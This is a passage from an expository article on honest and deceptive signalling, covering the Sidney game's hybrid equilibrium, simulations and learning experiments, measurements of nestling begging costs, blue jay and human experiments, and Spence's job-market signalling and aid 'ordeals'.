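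When at most 15% of the population started with the signalling strategy, populations usually ended up with nobody signalling and donors giving anyway. Signalling took over more often as its starting share rose from 20% to 40%, and from 45% upwards it was the only stable outcome that populations reached. At the higher mutation rates, no strategy took over. The outcome that evolved from random populations also had a higher average inclusive fitness, at 1.323 compared with 1.155 for signalling.

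The payoffs in these runs favoured silence, since an uninformed donor did best to give to everyone. Hamblin therefore drew a million other sets of payoffs at random, keeping only those for which the signalling outcome was stable. Every set he kept had at least one other stable outcome. In 91% of them, the alternatives included silence with donors that always give, and in the other 9% they included silence with donors that never give. He did not run the genetic algorithm on these sets, so the results show how common the alternatives are but not how often the algorithm would reach them. Hamblin and Hurd later published the analysis in the journal article *When will evolution lead to deceptive signaling* (2009).

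### How honesty and lying can coexist

In a hybrid equilibrium, a cry costs too little to keep every chick honest, and we can calculate how many healthy chicks lie and how many cries parents answer with food. Suppose a fifth of chicks in the running example are needy, so an uninformed parent would feed none, and a cry costs 0.1 instead of the 0.35 needed for full honesty.

Healthy chicks will go on doing both things only if lying and keeping quiet pay equally well. Let q be the share of cries that parents honour. A healthy chick that lies loses c for certain and gains b − kd with probability q. The two balance when q(b − kd) = c, so

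q = c/(b − kd) = 0.1/0.35 ≈ 0.29

A needy chick gains 0.75 from a meal, compared with 0.35 for a chick that is not needy. At this response rate, it gains 0.21 on average by crying and loses only 0.1, so needy chicks always cry.

Parents must also do equally well by honouring a cry or ignoring it. Feeding a needy chick raises a parent's inclusive fitness by ka − d, and feeding a healthy one lowers it by d − kb. If L is the share of healthy chicks that lie, gains and losses balance when m(ka − d) = (1 − m)L(d − kb), so

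L = m(ka − d)/((1 − m)(d − kb)) = (0.2 × 0.15)/(0.8 × 0.05) = 0.75

Out of 100 chicks, 20 needy ones and 60 healthy ones cry, so only one in four cries is honest. Parents respond to about 29% of cries. This could mean that every parent responds 29% of the time, or that 29% of parents always respond and the rest never do. The same applies to the chicks.

The hybrid equilibrium exists only if L is below 1, which requires that an uninformed parent would keep the food. In the running example, the equilibrium therefore disappears once more than a quarter of chicks are needy.

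### Who gains from partly honest signals

In the hybrid equilibrium, a parent does equally well by feeding a crying chick or ignoring it, so we can calculate its payoff as if it always kept the food. The parent would then survive for certain, and its chick would survive with probability 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.42, before subtracting the cost of crying. That gives the parent 1 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 1.21, the same as when no chick signals. But 80% of chicks cry at a cost of 0.1, which lowers the parent's inclusive fitness by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04, to 1.17. The parent shares in the cost of the signals but gains nothing from the information, because false cries are common enough to make responding no better than not responding.

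A healthy chick's inclusive fitness is 1.00, the same as in silence. A needy chick's rises from 0.6 in silence to about 0.714, because it sometimes gets fed. The table compares the averages when a fifth of chicks are needy.

| Outcome | Signaller | Donor | Average signal cost per chick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, nobody fed | 0.92 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Costly honesty, cry costs 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.205 | 0.07 |
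| Hybrid, cry costs 0.1 | 0.943 | 1.17 | 0.08 |

Both parties do worse here in the hybrid equilibrium, where the signal is low-cost and partly honest, than with the high-cost, fully honest signal. Each cry costs less than a third as much, but four times as many chicks cry, so the total cost is higher. Among 100 pairs, there would be about 142 survivors with no signalling, 147 with the fully honest signal and 141 in the hybrid equilibrium.

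The formula for L does not contain c, so raising the cost of a low-cost cry does not reduce lying until the cost reaches the minimum for full honesty. Until then, three quarters of healthy chicks still lie, and parents respond more often, which gives the chicks a reason to bear the higher cost. The parent's loss grows with the cost and is greatest just below 0.35, where its inclusive fitness falls to about 1.07. Just above 0.35, where honesty becomes stable, its inclusive fitness could be about 1.205.

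### Cycles around the mixture

Populations may never settle on these exact shares. Kane and Zollman explain that when only the four strategies in the mixture are present, the shares of chicks and parents using each one circle the hybrid equilibrium in closed loops under the replicator dynamics. If a few animals use other strategies, those strategies die out and the population returns to the cycle. In Harrington and colleagues' simulations, which update the population one generation at a time instead of continuously, it spirals outwards, with growing swings between honesty and deception.

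Game theorists have traditionally treated this failure to settle as a defect of the dynamics. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* takes up the opposite view, proposed by Papadimitriou and Piliouras in 2019, that whatever learning leads to should count as the game's outcome, even if it is a cycle. On that view, partly honest begging is a valid prediction even if the shares never stop changing.

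The hybrid equilibrium is not peculiar to the Sidney game. Kane and Zollman report that Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger found it in several signalling games with partial conflict in 2013. That paper also warned that a hybrid population can look like an honest one with some noise. To tell them apart, biologists would have to check whether signallers differ in how honest they are and whether receivers differ in how readily they respond. (The next section describes an experiment that looked for such a mixture among human players.)

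### Which is easier to reach, partial or full honesty?

Kane and Zollman (2015) compared the hybrid equilibrium with costly honesty across the whole range of the game. They drew 1,000 random games in which costly honesty was an equilibrium and the parties' interests conflicted, started each from 1,000 random populations, and ran them for 10,000 generations. In almost half of the games, hardly any starting populations reached honest signalling. Populations reached it most often when the signal cost little more than the minimum.

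They then drew 1,000 random games in which the signal's cost was too low for full honesty but a hybrid equilibrium existed, and ran each for 50,000 generations because change is slow near that equilibrium. The hybrid equilibrium was much more likely to evolve in these games than full honesty had been in the others. It evolved most often when the cost was low but not close to zero. This agrees with the formula for q, which implies that as the cost approaches zero, parents respond to almost no cries and the hybrid equilibrium becomes hard to distinguish from silence.

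These are different games, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen in a population that could use either kind of signal. Kane and Zollman therefore gave chicks a choice between a costly cry, a low-cost cry and silence. In most of these games, more starting populations reached the hybrid equilibrium with the low-cost cry than reached honesty with the costly one. Costly honesty did better only when each cry's cost was very low for its type. They conclude that partly honest signals should be more common in nature than fully honest, costly ones, and suggest that this could explain why several field studies have found signals to have low costs.

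Kane and Zollman's random games cover payoffs evenly, but the payoffs in real families may fall within a small part of that range. The contest between the two cries also leaves out cases where no hybrid equilibrium exists, such as the running example with half the chicks needy. The simulations didn't include mutation or chance effects, though Kane and Zollman cite later work by Huttegger and Zollman on a similar game in which mutation made the hybrid equilibrium more important.

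The hybrid equilibrium is easy to reach, but in the running example with a fifth of chicks needy, both parties did worse in it than with honest costly signalling.

Small populations may behave differently. Harrington and colleagues found that simulated populations of 100 and 1,000 did not reproduce the swings between honesty and deception. Their selection method may be part of the reason. It repeatedly picks the best of a small random group, and they note that earlier work had shown it cannot settle on a stable mixture of strategies. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite a study by Catteeuw, Manderick and Han in which full honesty was rarer in finite populations and less stable in smaller ones.

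### Learners that stop signalling

In 2025, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi replaced evolving populations with pairs of artificial learners. The learners use Q-learning, in which each player keeps an estimate of each action's payoff and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate. Each pair played 500 rounds, the first 50 of them random, and the researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each set of payoffs. The signaller could stay silent, send a weak signal costing 0.25 or send a strong one costing 0.75.

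The table gives their main results, with the payoffs converted to the letters used here. In all three cases a is 1, as in Maynard Smith's original game.

| k | b | d | Signallers that learned never to signal | What most donors learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 83.3% | always keep (97.1%) |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 46.1% | always give (94.6%) |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 82.4% | always give (48.2%) |

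These were the most common strategies, but two of them appeared in fewer than half the runs. In the third case, 38.5% of donors learned to alternate between giving and keeping. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that the game provides no incentive for honest signalling.

That conclusion is too strong, because their donors had no use for a signal. Within a run, the signaller was thirsty in either all 500 rounds or none, so a donor could learn from its own payoffs whether giving was worthwhile. The learning rule also based each player's choice on what both had done in the previous round, so a donor could not respond to the current signal, although the paper describes it as seeing the signal before acting.

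With these payoffs, letting need vary would not have helped. A donor benefits from knowing the signaller's need only if d/k lies between b and a. In the three cases, d/k is 1.6, 0.125 and about 0.06. The first is above a, so the donor should keep the resource even if the signaller is dying. The other two are below b, so the donor should give even to a healthy signaller.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also argue from the payoffs that, for any given action by the donor, the signaller does better to stay silent. This is true, but a costly signal can only leave the signaller better off by changing the donor's action, which their argument holds fixed. Their simulations show that learners tend to drop a costly signal that has no effect, which both sides of the debate would expect.

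### Learners that can use a signal

An earlier experiment, reported in Catteeuw and Manderick's *Honesty and deception in populations of selfish, adaptive individuals*, tested honesty more fairly. It also used Q-learning, but its signallers were needy in a random half of the games, and its donors could respond to the signal they had just received. A hundred learners met in random pairs, and each played about 10,000 games in each role. Without the resource, a needy signaller died and a healthy one survived 80% of the time. A donor that gave the resource away also survived 80% of the time.

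Some populations learned to signal honestly, so the game can provide an incentive to do so. But this happened in only a small part of the range where honest signalling was stable, near a signal cost of 0.15 and a relatedness of 0.24. In much of the rest of that range, signallers learned to stay silent and donors learned to give to everyone. Catteeuw and Manderick never saw honest signalling in games where another equilibrium was better for one party and no worse for the other.

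There is a simpler explanation for the silent populations than that learners chose the better equilibrium. Learners start by acting more or less at random, so early signals carry little information about need. Donors therefore do best to respond to the average signaller, which with these payoffs means giving to everyone if relatedness is above one third. Once donors give to everyone, signalling brings no benefit. Because close relatives had no need to signal, this also fits another of their results, that at a signal cost of 0.2 communication became more common as relatedness fell, until it suddenly stopped.

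Catteeuw and Manderick also found a mix of honesty and lying where full honesty was not stable. At a signal cost of 0.1 and a relatedness of 0.25, needy signallers almost always signalled, healthy ones did so about half the time, and donors gave in response to about 90% of signals. They compare this to the hybrid equilibrium, but the learners lied and trusted far more than they would at that equilibrium, where, for these payoffs, healthy signallers signal only 16% of the time and donors respond to 62% of signals.

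The way the donors learned probably explains the excess trust. Giving after a signal always brings a donor the same payoff, while keeping the resource brings a high or a low one depending on whether the signaller was lying. After a few low payoffs in a row, a donor can wrongly conclude that keeping is worse. It then rarely keeps the resource, so it takes a long time to discover the mistake. Signallers can therefore lie more often than they could against donors that knew the true average payoffs.

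### Costly signals without hidden need

In all these models the signal is about something the donor cannot see. In *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026) simulated agents with no such hidden state. Each agent can send any of 100 signals with different costs, and decides whether to cooperate based on the signal it receives from its partner. The signals have no meaning at first and acquire one only through how others respond.

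Costly signals still evolved. A signal's frequency depended less on its cost than on how much cooperation it brought. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by exploiting a cooperative partner, a successful signal attracted exploiters and lost its value, and the population switched to another. In the Stag Hunt, where both players do best by cooperating, populations settled on a narrow range of less costly signals.

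Abolhasani and colleagues' results suggest that a population with many signals to choose from is less likely to keep using a needlessly costly one, at least when its members largely share the same interests. The results don't show that chicks could avoid costly begging in the same way, because healthy chicks would copy any cry that parents trusted if it cost less than the minimum needed to keep begging honest.

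## Evidence from chicks, blue jays and human players

Each cry should cost a chick more under costly honesty than in a hybrid equilibrium, and nothing where chicks with different degrees of need use the same free signal. Biologists studying nests have therefore mostly tried to distinguish these outcomes by measuring the cost of begging. In experiments with captive birds and with people, researchers have set the cost themselves.

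### How much energy chicks spend on begging

Theorists treated begging as costly for years before anyone published a measurement. In *The Energetic Cost of Begging in Nestling Passerines*, McCarty (1996) sealed nestlings of seven songbird species in a glass chamber and measured how much oxygen they used, first at rest and then when he made them beg by tapping, moving or shading the chamber. Thirteen tree swallows used 27% more energy in the begging trials than at rest. Seven European starlings used 5% more, too little to distinguish from chance in such a small sample. The swallows begged for slightly less than half of each trial, and while begging they used about 42% more energy than at rest. By comparison, a singing Carolina wren uses about four times its resting energy and a displaying sage grouse more than fifteen times.

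*Is there an energetic cost to begging in nestling tree swallows* (1996) reported a similar increase of 28%, and Bachman and Chappell measured 27% in 54 chicks in *The energetic cost of begging behaviour in nestling house wrens* (1998). They also filmed broods in 20 nestboxes to see how long chicks beg. Begging used only 0.02% of a three-day-old chick's daily energy and 0.22% of a ten-day-old's. The older chicks used about forty times as much energy on other movements as on begging.

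McCarty had instead calculated an upper limit. A swallow chick that begged at the laboratory rate for all 15 hours its parents can forage would use 12% of its daily energy on begging. Verhulst and Wiersma (1997), in *Is Begging Cheap?*, replied that begging can do a lot of harm even if it uses only a small share of the energy budget. Young birds put only 13–28% of their energy into growth and use most of the rest for maintenance and keeping warm. A chick that uses an extra 10% of its budget on begging might therefore have only half as much left for growth.

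This objection is weaker for the house wren figures. A ten-day-old wren uses only 2.3% as much energy on begging as it stores in new tissue, so it would grow only slightly less even if all the energy for begging came out of growth.

### How high the cost would have to be

Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2023), in *The trade-offs of honest and dishonest signals*, count McCarty's result among the evidence against the handicap principle. But a low cost doesn't by itself refute the costly version of the Sidney game. The minimum honest cost, b − kd, depends on what one meal is worth to a chick that doesn't need it. That may be very little, since by McCarty's figures a tree swallow chick gets roughly 69 feeds a day.

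If one feed matters a five-hundredth as much as the meal in the running example, b falls from 0.5 to 0.001, d from 0.3 to 0.0006, and the minimum honest cost from 0.35 to 0.0007. A field study could hardly detect such a small effect on survival. Yet the outcomes would still rank in the same order, because every gain and loss in the game shrinks by the same factor. If half the chicks were needy, both parties would still do worse with honest begging than with silence.

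The energy a chick spends begging has to be weighed against the value of the meal it might get, and McCarty's measurements allow a rough comparison. A 20-gram swallow chick uses about 1.6 joules in ten seconds of begging. A feed delivers about 545 joules, of which the chick can absorb perhaps 380. If a chick in a brood of five begs for ten seconds at every visit and gets one feed in five, it spends about 8 joules for each feed, or 2% of what it absorbs.

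Energy use alone could therefore deter a well-fed chick from begging only if the meal were worth barely more to it than its share of the parent's loss. This is possible, because a full chick may not be able to digest much more. But then its interests nearly match its parent's, and almost no deterrent is needed to keep its begging honest. If the meal is worth much more than that to a well-fed chick, either something other than energy use keeps begging honest or begging isn't fully honest.

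To decide between these possibilities, biologists would have to express the cost of the cry, the chick's gain and the parent's loss in terms of survival or later reproduction. Verhulst and Wiersma suggest using growth to make this conversion, since ornithologists know relatively well how a chick's growth affects its prospects. That would help measure the chick's cost and gain, but not what a parent loses by delivering one more feed.

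### Growth, health and predators

Begging can harm a chick in ways that its oxygen use doesn't measure. Kilner (2001), in *A growth cost of begging in captive canary chicks*, reported experimental evidence that extra begging impairs growth. This harm is closer to the one that matters for honesty, because a chick that exaggerates its hunger has to beg more than it otherwise would.

In a real nest, however, a chick that begs more usually gets more food, which might make up for the harm. Moreno-Rueda and Redondo (2012), in *Benefits of Extra Begging Fail to Compensate for Immunological Costs*, tested this with southern shrikes. They made two of three similar-sized nestmates beg a lot and the third only a little. One of the two hard-begging chicks got the same amount of food as the third chick, and the other got 25% more. The extra food did not make up for the harm to the chick's immune system.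 If exaggerated begging gets a shrike chick about 25% more food in the wild, it would not be worthwhile, as the costly model requires. A much larger gain in food could change the result.

Experiments on other species have given different results. Moreno-Rueda, Redondo and colleagues (2012), in *Oxidative Stress Mediates Physiological Costs of Begging in Magpie (Pica pica) Nestlings*, link the costs of begging to oxidative stress, a form of chemical damage that can accompany a high metabolic rate. *A Long-Term Experimental Study Demonstrates the Costs of Begging* argues that many experiments ended too soon to detect harm, since most lasted less than a day and chicks beg throughout their time in the nest. In its own five-day experiment with house sparrows, chicks that had to beg more used more energy overall, although the difference was not statistically significant in any single session.

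In the most direct recent test, *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* (2025), Parejo-Pulido, Redondo and colleagues made spotless starling chicks beg more while keeping their food constant. They measured body mass, immunity and oxidative stress together and found no harm. They were testing for the kind of cost that the Sidney game assumes, one that doesn't depend on how well fed the chick is. They describe the earlier evidence for such a cost as inconclusive, partly because many studies relied on a single measure of health. Lichtenstein and Dearborn (2004) had already called the evidence for direct costs "surprisingly weak" and noted that this weakness was reviving interest in models of cost-free signals.

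Begging may also attract predators. The biologist David Haskell broadcast begging calls from artificial nests, and according to a summary of his research grant on Grantome, begging increased predation risk more at ground nests than at tree nests. In a similar test with red-winged blackbird calls, predators attacked the 35 nests with recorded begging slightly more often than the 35 silent ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. McDonald and colleagues (2009) point out that an unfamiliar object used as an artificial nest, such as a cane basket, may frighten predators away or attract them.

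Comparisons between species give indirect support for a predation cost. McDonald and colleagues note that chicks beg more quietly and at a higher pitch in species with higher nest predation, and that chicks of several species beg less or stop when adults give an alarm call. *Nest predation and the evolution of nestling begging calls* (1999) concludes that predation has favoured calls that are hard to locate, and that attracting predators is a direct cost of begging. If so, natural selection has already reduced the cost that biologists are trying to measure. Predation could also discourage lying more than the risk to one chick suggests, because a predator that finds the nest may take the liar's siblings too.

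### When parents don't feed the hungriest chick

However costly begging is, it can be useful to parents only if they respond to it. In *Unpredictable environments lead to the evolution of parental neglect in birds*, Caro and colleagues (2016) combined results from many species and found that parents respond to begging in markedly different ways. Tree swallows feed the chick that begs most, while blue-footed boobies and hoopoes sometimes neglect begging chicks and feed larger ones instead. As *Size matters but hunger prevails* summarises the finding, parents in poor and unpredictable environments may favour chicks that show good condition over chicks that show need.

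The Sidney game can explain some of this if we distinguish a chick's hunger from its need, which in the game means how much it gains from a meal. When food is plentiful, the hungriest chick probably gains the most. When food is scarce, a small, starving chick may die even if its parent feeds it, so the meal does more for a stronger sibling. The parent then has little reason to feed the starving chick, even if its cry of hunger is honest.

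Chicks still signal when their begging is neglected, though, so this neglect is not silent pooling. According to Caro and colleagues, chicks in every bird species with parental care seem to have signals, such as calls, postures and bright mouths, that improve their chance of being fed. A booby chick might beg because its parents sometimes respond, as would also happen in a hybrid equilibrium, or because begging brings food in years when there is enough for the whole brood. We can't tell which from the parents' average response.

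The measurements from nests make it unlikely that energy use alone keeps begging honest in most songbirds. But low costs are compatible with a hybrid equilibrium, with cost-free signals that group different degrees of need together, and with costly honest signalling if a meal is worth little to a well-fed chick.

### Blue jays that could lie

An experimenter who designs the game can avoid this problem by setting the payoff for lying. Polnaszek and Stephens (2014, *Why not lie?*) trained pairs of blue jays in neighbouring cages to play a signalling game for food. Red lights visible only to the sender showed which of two states applied. The sender then hopped onto one of two perches, and the receiver responded by choosing a perch of its own. The receiver got food if its choice matched the state.

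In one treatment the sender also got food when the receiver chose correctly, so neither bird gained from deception. In the other, the sender did better if the receiver always acted as if one particular state were true. Polnaszek and Stephens varied the cost of signalling by making the sender fly back and forth several times before it could use the perch.

When the birds' interests matched, senders were honest whether signalling was costly or not. When their interests conflicted, senders often lied if the cost was low and became more honest as it rose. Receivers followed signals more often when the signals were reliable. The senders' behaviour in both treatments agrees with the Sidney game.

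Polnaszek and Stephens presented the experiment as a test of the handicap principle. Számadó and Penn (2015), in *Why does costly signalling evolve?*, praised its design but denied that it tested the principle. Zahavi thought that receivers trust a signal because they can see what it costs, but the receiving jays could not see the flights. He and Grafen also treated the cost as the signaller's choice, whereas the experimenters imposed it on the jays. Grafen's model also requires a signal to be costlier for worse signallers, but each jay had to make the same flights in both states.

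These points weaken the case for Zahavi's principle much more than the case for the Sidney game. Számadó and Penn themselves say that the jay experiment has the same structure as Maynard Smith's game, so it tests the signaller's condition in that game quite directly, though through learning rather than evolution. They doubt that a result about trained birds hopping between perches can show how natural signals evolved, and regard the experiment as a proof of concept.

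Another of Számadó and Penn's objections matters more for the question of waste. They argue that if the experimenters had required the extra flights only when the sender lied, the signals would have stayed honest at no cost to honest birds. The experiment shows that making lies costly can prevent them, but not that honest signallers must bear a cost too. In the same issue of the journal, Polnaszek and Stephens (2015) took a more moderate position in *Why are signals reliable?*, writing that costs can be necessary for honesty, but not always.

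### People who could lie

The jays' behaviour at low cost raises the question of whether signals can still carry some information when lying is worthwhile. Rubin, Bruner and colleagues tested this with human players in a laboratory in *Communication without common interest* (2020). Signalling in their game cost too little to align the interests of sender and receiver, so the theory predicted that signals would be only partly informative. Players did learn to communicate partially. In an earlier version, *Communication Without the Cooperative Principle* (2015), they contrasted the result with the philosopher Paul Grice's view that conversation is a cooperative activity in which speakers try to make themselves understood.

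This partial communication supports the hybrid equilibrium over the simpler view that communication should collapse once the cost falls below the minimum for full honesty. But on its own it is weak evidence for the exact mixture of strategies that the theory predicts, because a group in which some people dislike lying, or a group still learning the rules, would also send partly informative signals.

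An experimenter could test the mixture more strictly by raising the cost of a signal while keeping it below the minimum for full honesty. In the running example, where a fifth of chicks are needy, doubling the cost from 0.1 to 0.2 would raise the response rate from 29% to 57% without reducing lying. People who were simply reluctant to lie, or who lied less as the cost rose, would behave differently.

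A second laboratory game separated the cost of an honest signal from the cost of a lie. In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, 196 students played in nine conditions. Depending on the condition, sending a strong signal cost high-quality signallers money, was free, or earned them money. The experimenters separately varied whether a strong signal cost more than a weak one and whether the difference was greater for low-quality signallers.

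Reliability depended much more on how costs differed between signals and signallers than on whether honest signallers bore a cost. Számadó and colleagues report that honesty appeared in every condition where a strong signal was relatively costlier for low-quality signallers, including conditions where high-quality signallers profited from sending it. For human players at least, this confirms the theoretical result that a signal can be honest without burdening honest signallers. It doesn't show that chicks have such a signal, because no one can impose a cost on a chick's begging only when it is well fed.

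### What would have happened without signals

None of these studies measured whether both parties would have done better without signals. The jay experiment could not have shown a loss for both, because the receiving jay had no share in the sender's payoff. A receiver that doesn't share the signal's cost can always ignore the signal and do as well as it would without one, so honest signalling can't leave it worse off. The same is true of human players who keep only their own winnings. In the Sidney game, the donor loses because it bears part of the signaller's cost through their relatedness, k.

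An experimenter could create such a stake by paying each player a share k of what the other earns, and then have some groups play with the signal and others without it. The groups without it would need enough rounds for receivers to learn whether giving to everyone is worthwhile. If the theory is right, both players should earn more without the signal at some payoffs and less at others, once their share of the other's earnings is included.

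In a nest the stake already exists, but it is hard to test what would happen without begging. If a biologist prevented chicks from begging for a day, parents used to begging would probably still wait for it, and the chicks would go hungry. A short experiment could therefore make begging look useful to the chick even where both chick and parent would be better off without it. Comparing species whose parents respond to begging with species whose parents often ignore it would not solve this, because the two groups also tend to differ in how much food they can find.

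## The same loss in labour markets and aid programmes

An employer, unlike the donor in the Sidney game, has no stake in the signaller's welfare. Costly signals can still leave every job applicant worse off while the employer gains nothing. Economists had worked this out almost twenty years before Maynard Smith published his game.

### Schooling that teaches nothing

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considers an employer who can't tell how productive an applicant will be. In his example, less able workers produce 1 and able workers produce 2, and the employer pays each worker what it expects that worker to produce. Workers can buy any amount of schooling, y. It costs a less able worker y and an able one y/2, counting effort as well as money. The schooling doesn't change what anyone produces.

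Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Reaching y* raises any worker's pay by 1, but a less able worker gives up y* to get there and an able worker gives up y*/2. If y* is between 1 and 2, only able workers gain from the schooling, which gives a separating equilibrium. At the lowest such level, y* = 1, an able worker has 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 left after schooling, and a less able worker, who gets no schooling, has 1.

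If nobody went to school, the employer would pay everyone the average product, which is 2 − q when a share q of workers is less able. Less able workers always prefer this to signalling, because 2 − q is more than 1. Able workers prefer it too if 2 − q is more than 1.5, that is, if fewer than half of all workers are less able.

| Share of less able workers | Pay without schooling | Change for able workers | Change for less able workers | Average change |
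|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 1.7 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.35 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 80% | 1.2 | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.10 |

The employer does equally well in every row, because it always pays its workers exactly what they produce on average.

The required schooling doesn't depend on q, just as the minimum cost that keeps a cry honest doesn't depend on how many chicks are needy. If one worker in a hundred is less able, each of the other 99 gives up 0.5 to avoid being mistaken for that one, and keeps 1.5. If nobody used schooling as a signal, each would earn 1.99.

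Separation works for a different reason here than in the Sidney game. In that game, a cry costs every chick the same, but a needy chick gains more from the meal. In Spence's market, the higher wage is worth the same to everyone, but schooling costs able workers less. If it costs them a fraction r of what it costs the less able, they have to give up only r to separate themselves. Spence shows that able workers can then gain from signalling if q, the share of less able workers, is above r. At r = 0.1, they can gain when more than a tenth of workers are less able, although the less able still lose.

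Nothing in the model keeps y* at the lowest level that identifies able workers. If employers expect 1.9 units of schooling from an able worker, able workers will get 1.9 units, and employers will learn no more than they would have at 1. Spence gives an example in which men and women are equally productive and have the same schooling costs, but employers expect 1.1 units from able men and 1.9 from able women. After paying for schooling, the able men keep 1.45 and the able women 1.05, and employers never see anything that contradicts their expectations.

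Schooling can persist even when it carries no information. Suppose half of all workers are less able, and employers assume that anyone with less than 0.4 units of schooling is one of them. Every worker then does better to get 0.4 units, and employers pay them all 1.5, as they would without any schooling. The schooling is pure waste, and this can happen even if it costs everyone the same.

### When employers can use the information

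Spence's example makes signalling look worse than it often is, because the information doesn't affect output. He acknowledges the objection that schooling may help put the right people in the right jobs.

A small extension shows how large this benefit would have to be. Suppose an employer that can identify an able worker gives that worker a more suitable job, which raises output from 2 to 2 + t. The pay gap between schooled and unschooled workers is then 1 + t, so the schooling needed to deter the less able also rises to 1 + t, and an able worker gives up half of that. Society gains t and loses (1 + t)/2, so it comes out ahead only if t is above 1, which means the better job must raise the able worker's output by more than half.

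In *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, Autor (2016) contrasts this with the usual view that information is a public good, which markets undersupply. A market can supply too much information when each worker pays to be recognised but much of the gain comes at other workers' expense.

Stiglitz (1975), in *The Theory of "Screening," Education, and the Distribution of Income*, studies education as a way of sorting workers by ability. He concludes that its private and social returns differ, so the market will not generally provide the right amount. This problem can arise even when nobody can fake the signal. Suppose a perfectly accurate test costs 0.6 in Spence's example, where half the workers are less able. If nobody takes the test, an able worker earns 1.5 untested and would keep only 1.4 after paying for it. But if all the other able workers take it, employers will pay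 untested workers 1, so the test is worth taking. Both outcomes are equilibria, and every worker is worse off with testing.

If the test costs less than 0.5, able workers will take it even when nobody else does, so the untested pool cannot last. If it costs 0.3, able workers gain 0.2 and less able workers lose 0.5, while total output stays the same.

### The intuitive criterion

Spence's market has so many equilibria because employers can believe almost anything about a level of schooling that nobody chooses. In *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, Cho and Kreps (1987) proposed ways to rule out implausible beliefs of this kind. The best known is the *intuitive criterion*. An equilibrium fails this test if there is an unused signal that one type would gain by sending if recognised, and that no other type could gain by sending, whatever the receiver believed (*The Cho-Kreps Intuitive Criterion*,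 course handout, 2017).

In the market where 30% of workers are less able and nobody goes to school, everyone earns 1.7. Suppose one worker has 0.4 units of schooling. An able worker recognised as able would keep 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, which is more than 1.7, but a less able worker would keep at most 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. Only an able worker could gain from this schooling, so the employer should pay 2, and able workers will then start to buy it. The same argument works for any amount of schooling between q and 2q, so the equilibrium without schooling always fails.

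The criterion also eliminates needlessly high requirements. If y* is 1.5, an able worker who stops at 1.1 saves 0.2, while less able workers would lose by reaching 1.1 even if employers took them to be able. According to Noldeke and van Damme (1990), Cho and Kreps showed that only the best separating equilibrium survives in their version of Spence's model. In the example, able workers then keep 1.5 and the others 1, but everyone would still prefer to earn 1.7 without schooling.

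Cho and Kreps's own paper discusses an objection from Stiglitz. The criterion's argument against pooling compares each worker's prospects with a wage of 1.7 for the unschooled, and it holds that wage fixed while changing the wage for the schooled. But if able workers started to buy 0.4 units of schooling, employers would infer that unschooled workers were less able and pay them only 1. A less able worker would then prefer 0.4 units, with up to 1.6 left over, to no schooling. So 0.4 units would no longer prove ability, and able workers would have to buy more until they reached 1 unit.

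Other economists have looked for tests without this defect. Cai, Riley and Ye (2006), in *Imperfect Signaling and the Local Credibility Test*, let several similar types deviate together, and say their test avoids selecting separating equilibria "when they do not make sense". Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) list approaches that make signals noisy or costly to observe, or that derive the meaning of an unused signal from how players learn.

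Evolutionary models often favour different outcomes because their agents don't reason about what an unfamiliar signal must mean. In Huttegger and Zollman's simulations of the Sidney game, for example, silence was more common than honest signalling. In evolutionary models of Spence's game, a mixed outcome in which some less able workers also buy the signal is stable over a wide range of payoffs.

The two approaches sometimes agree about the Sidney game. If half the chicks are needy, a parent feeds them all when they stay silent. A needy chick could then gain nothing by crying, even if its parent believed it, so silence passes the intuitive criterion. If only a fifth are needy, the parent feeds none. A cry that costs slightly more than 0.35 would then benefit a needy chick that was believed and could never benefit a healthy one, so silence fails. Spence's market without schooling always fails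 the test because an able worker there earns less than 2 and, unlike a chick that already gets the whole meal, has something to gain from being recognised.

### Hardship as a screen for aid

Aid programmes resemble the nest more closely than the labour market does, since needy people ask for help and a donor decides who gets it. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) argue that a programme may do better if it deliberately makes asking unpleasant, through requirements they call *ordeals*. Eyal and Herlitz later give examples from healthcare, including long waits, travel and form-filling.

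In Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, one person would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a transfer and another would gain 10. An ordeal that takes 11 units from each applicant keeps the second person away and leaves the first with a net gain of 89. The ordeal has to take at least as much as an undeserving applicant would gain, as in the Sidney game when the signaller has no stake in the donor's survival.

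Whether this is better than giving to everyone depends on what share of applicants are needy. Suppose the money for each transfer could do 50 units of good elsewhere. Each transfer to someone who isn't needy then wastes 40 units, while the ordeal leaves each needy person 11 units worse off. The ordeal is worthwhile only if fewer than about 78% of those who would apply without it are needy. Above that share, the ordeal's harm to the needy outweighs the savings from turning others away.

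Some restrictions on aid hurt an impostor far more than the intended recipient. Nichols and Zeckhauser give an example in which a high earner pays a tax that goes to a low earner. The government can observe income but not ability, so the high earner could work less and claim the transfer. When the low earner can work as much as he likes, he earns 4.375, and the largest transfer that doesn't tempt the high earner is 1.25. Capping recipients' earnings at 3.6 makes posing as a low earner less attractive, so the transfer can rise to 1.575. Even with the cap, the low earner's utility rises from 3.454 to 3.500, and the two earners' combined utility rises from 7.237 to 7.248.

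Similarly, a programme can replace part of a cash payment with basic housing. A poor family that would have rented such housing anyway loses nothing, while someone with a hidden income finds the offer less attractive. But Nichols and Zeckhauser warn that their two-person examples probably overstate the gains. Any practical restriction will let in some impostors and keep out some of the needy.

### Applying for aid in Indonesia

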